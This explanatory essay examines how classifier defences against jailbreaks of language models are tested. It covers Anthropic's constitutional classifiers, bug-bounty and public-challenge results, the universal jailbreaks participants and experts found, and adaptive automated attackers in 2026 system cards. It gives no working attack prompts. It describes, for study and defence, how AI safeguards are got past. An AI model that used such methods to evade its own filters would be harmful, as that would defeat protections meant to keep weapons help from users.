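Attackers who adapt to a defence can beat it even when it stops nearly every attack in a fixed test set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that overcame twelve published defences for language models, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. In *STACK* (2025), researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did the same to a pipeline of filters that had stopped almost all earlier attacks.

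Developers can test the same classifier design on stored attacks and against people who study it. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of doing both.

### Two classifiers and a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put two classifiers around a language model. One checks the user's prompt and the other checks the model's answer. A "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, sets out what they should block. The chemical-weapons version, for instance, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry. The developers turn these rules into classifiers as follows:

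1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests for every category in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks, which join the training data.
4. The developers train both classifiers on the result, together with ordinary harmless text to keep false alarms down.

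The output classifier updates its score after every token, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reason that someone without scientific training would need help with many steps of making a weapon and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help them little. A filter can therefore meet this goal even if it misses some harmful prompts.

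### A prototype that held and a version that scored well

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic made its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model. It then invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers using a marking scheme, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

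Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the classifiers, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reported attacks got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. When an answer counted only if it matched the unguarded model's in full, no attack got more than five. A fault in the software around the classifiers had made one attack appear to succeed completely.

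The prototype that achieved this robustness also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is too much for any public service.

The well-known score on a fixed set of attacks comes from a later version, whose classifiers were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, covered only chemical weapons and protected the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, describes a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points.

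Sharma and colleagues tried to make this a test of generalisation. They discarded prompts that did not work on an unguarded model, and built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' data augmentation. But they also chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible, apparently in the same collection, so the score may be slightly inflated.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the queries from the prototype's bounty. Claude's own safety training let through about 14% of them, and the prototype let through 0.5%. Classifiers built with the later method let through fewer still, while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues caution that the attackers had not designed these queries to beat the later classifiers, a weakness this test shares with the 2017 image competition.

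### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was guarded against chemical-weapons questions, apparently by the later kind of classifier. The challenge ran for seven days and had eight levels with one question each. Anthropic counted 339 participants (apparently those who passed at least the first level), more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

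Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline universal jailbreak, and two had passed using less general methods. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic announced the first prizes only on the third day, so a longer contest with prizes from the start might have produced more successes.

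The later method looked better than the prototype on stored attacks, but the prototype withstood its human attackers and the public version did not. The comparison is loose, because the questions, topics and participants all differed, and the prototype had an obvious advantage in refusing 44% of traffic. Still, one would expect attacks developed against an older system to make newer systems look better.

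Nobody could have detected a universal jailbreak from the 4.4% success rate alone, because the rate would be the same whether every technique worked about one time in 23 or one technique in 23 always worked. Sharma and colleagues did check for universal jailbreaks, and found that no technique in their set got answers to all ten questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but they had checked only the techniques they had thought to include.

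### One finding in 198,000 attempts

Further testing found weaknesses in judging prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the earlier system's two classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, they first screen conversations with a less compute-intensive classifier, which passes only suspicious ones to the main classifier.

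In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations much as Fomin's filters did. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

The team tested four systems through bounties, with maximum rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. A "high-risk" finding is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half of an unguarded model's score.

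| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.050% |

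Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. If successes came at random at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. The absence of an attack that answers all eight questions is even weaker evidence, because at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce no such attack about a third of the time.

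The reduction in computation is the better-supported achievement. The final version uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and nothing in the bounty results suggests that it is easier to break.

A clean bounty result does not rule out universal jailbreaks. In 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, nobody in the programme found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version's clean result comes from about a third as many attempts.

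Hours are also an imprecise measure of effort. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 1,736 hours on the final version, or 114 attempts an hour, so software probably sent many of them. An hour from an expert with good tools may achieve as much as a hundred from a beginner. The time needed to find an attack is more informative, but participants report it themselves and successes are rare. The four attacks that got answers to every question from the oldest system took 27 hours on average, the one on the exchange classifier took 100, and the single high-risk finding on the final version took 30.

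Cunningham and colleagues still used stored attacks to compare designs. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attacks by people or programs hired to find weaknesses), the best probe let through about 1.4%. Testing on stored attacks is a quick way to discard bad ideas, but it encourages overfitting, and for some comparisons they chose how to weight two classifiers by looking at the test results. They warn against relying on synthetic benchmarks alone and recommend regular testing by people.

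### Safeguards in the 2026 system cards

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. The classifiers "fully saturate" the evaluation on a fixed set of harmful requests, so the set can no longer distinguish this version from a better one.

The same card reports an adaptive test in which a language model without safeguards attacks the guarded model, using up to 400 calls. The attacker can detect when a request has been blocked and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task runs in an isolated environment, where a program checks whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor on this test.

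Three outside groups also tested the safeguards:

- **Trajectory Labs** spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit (working attack code) from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers did end up with an exploit after also using a weaker AI model.
- **10a Labs** ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
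- **Gray Swan** used an automated attacker. Of 100 harmful questions and 100 with both good and bad uses, it got useful information on two, both from the second group.

Anthropic does not treat the four exploits as serious failures of the safeguards because, it says, the second model supplied the critical steps and weaker models could probably have done as much unaided. The card presents that last point as an expectation and reports no test of it. The trial was also short. Its 74 hours were about 4% of the time that went into the final Constitutional Classifiers bounty, although the tasks were different and the testers were specialists.

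OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from the same month, have a similar mix. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates largely measure the model's own refusal training, which is one layer of a system that also has classifiers and monitoring. According to the system card, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also tested Astra against its newest automated attackers. If the fixed set consists of jailbreaks that testers found on older models, it favours Astra.

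Outside testing can help developers fix their classifiers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, credits UK AISI with more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in OpenAI's classifiers. These fixes are useful, but they don't show how many similar vulnerabilities remain.

### No 8/255 for language

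A short script can check whether an altered image stays within 8/255 of the original, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether altered text keeps its meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would forbid many harmless-looking rewrites that preserve a harmful request, and it would allow some one-word changes that reverse the request's meaning.

The prototype's bounty ran into this problem. In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants had reworded a question until it no longer asked for anything plainly harmful, or had collected points by getting the model to produce very long answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had mostly exploited the marking scheme rather than defeated the classifiers. When the team replayed a sample of the bounty's queries on a model with no safety training, only about 16% counted as successful, probably for the same reason.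 Bartoldson and colleagues had to ask people whether attacked pictures in image benchmarks still matched their labels, and a similar question arises with almost every attack on text.

The grader can also fail. In the public challenge, the language model that graded answers refused to grade about 1% of them overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results.

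In other respects, the developer of a chat service has an easier task than the designer of an image defence. Attackers usually lack the white-box access that RobustBench assumes, and the company can limit their queries, close their accounts and retrain the filter after an attack. Anthropic points out that it took none of these measures during the public challenge. It also gave participants a grader, while a real attacker would have to try out the model's instructions to learn whether they worked.

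These advantages depend on the company using them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* says that the company had given less priority to offline monitoring, the later analysis of stored conversations, because the results were not actionable enough. Scores on a set of attacks also don't measure whether a filter is left on in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging for contractors' conversations.

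### What an attack costs

One can read this history as a repeat of what happened with image defences. A defence scores well on attacks that its developers collected, and then someone who studies it finds a way through. The public challenge and the experts' results on the two-stage system both fit this pattern. On this reading, a low attack success rate on stored prompts is weak evidence of robustness to determined attackers, and "no universal jailbreak found" is an upper bound on robustness, like a score from AutoAttack.

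Robustness can also be judged by how much effort an attack takes. If one successful attack counts as failure, a filter broken in five minutes gets the same score of zero as one that takes an expert 100 hours to break. The difference in effort matters greatly to a company trying to keep most people from getting help with a weapon.

Anthropic's safety argument is that building a biological weapon would probably take a non-expert months and dozens of questions, so an attack would have to keep working throughout and leave the model's abilities intact. Many attacks weaken those abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers worry that the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find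 methods that weaken the model less.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how requiring more steps lowers an attacker's chance of success. Their version gives some credit for partial answers. If partial answers are instead worthless, and an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak that works at the first step will probably work at the tenth as well. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether such a jailbreak exists and who has it.

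The effort an attack requires also changes. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend 100 hours on it, but if they publish it, everyone else can find it with a web search. Anthropic therefore offers up to $45,000 for each new one, and its bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had circulated publicly since the programme began. It had learned of others privately and had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. This record is better evidence about ordinary misuse than any score on stored prompts, but it is Anthropic's own account and would not include attackers who keep their methods secret.

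Anthropic's 2026 system card grades jailbreaks on four scales: how much an attack adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. The card reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a much weaker claim than worst-case robustness, because an attack that is hard to find would not normally qualify as critical.

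Making attacks take more effort is a real gain, and the second reading is the better guide for a service that can monitor its users and repair its filter. But an estimate of the hours a person needs for an attack goes out of date as attack software improves. The experts who broke the two-stage system already relied on automated tools, so a developer who wants to claim that an attack takes 100 hours has to keep repeating the test with the best tools available.
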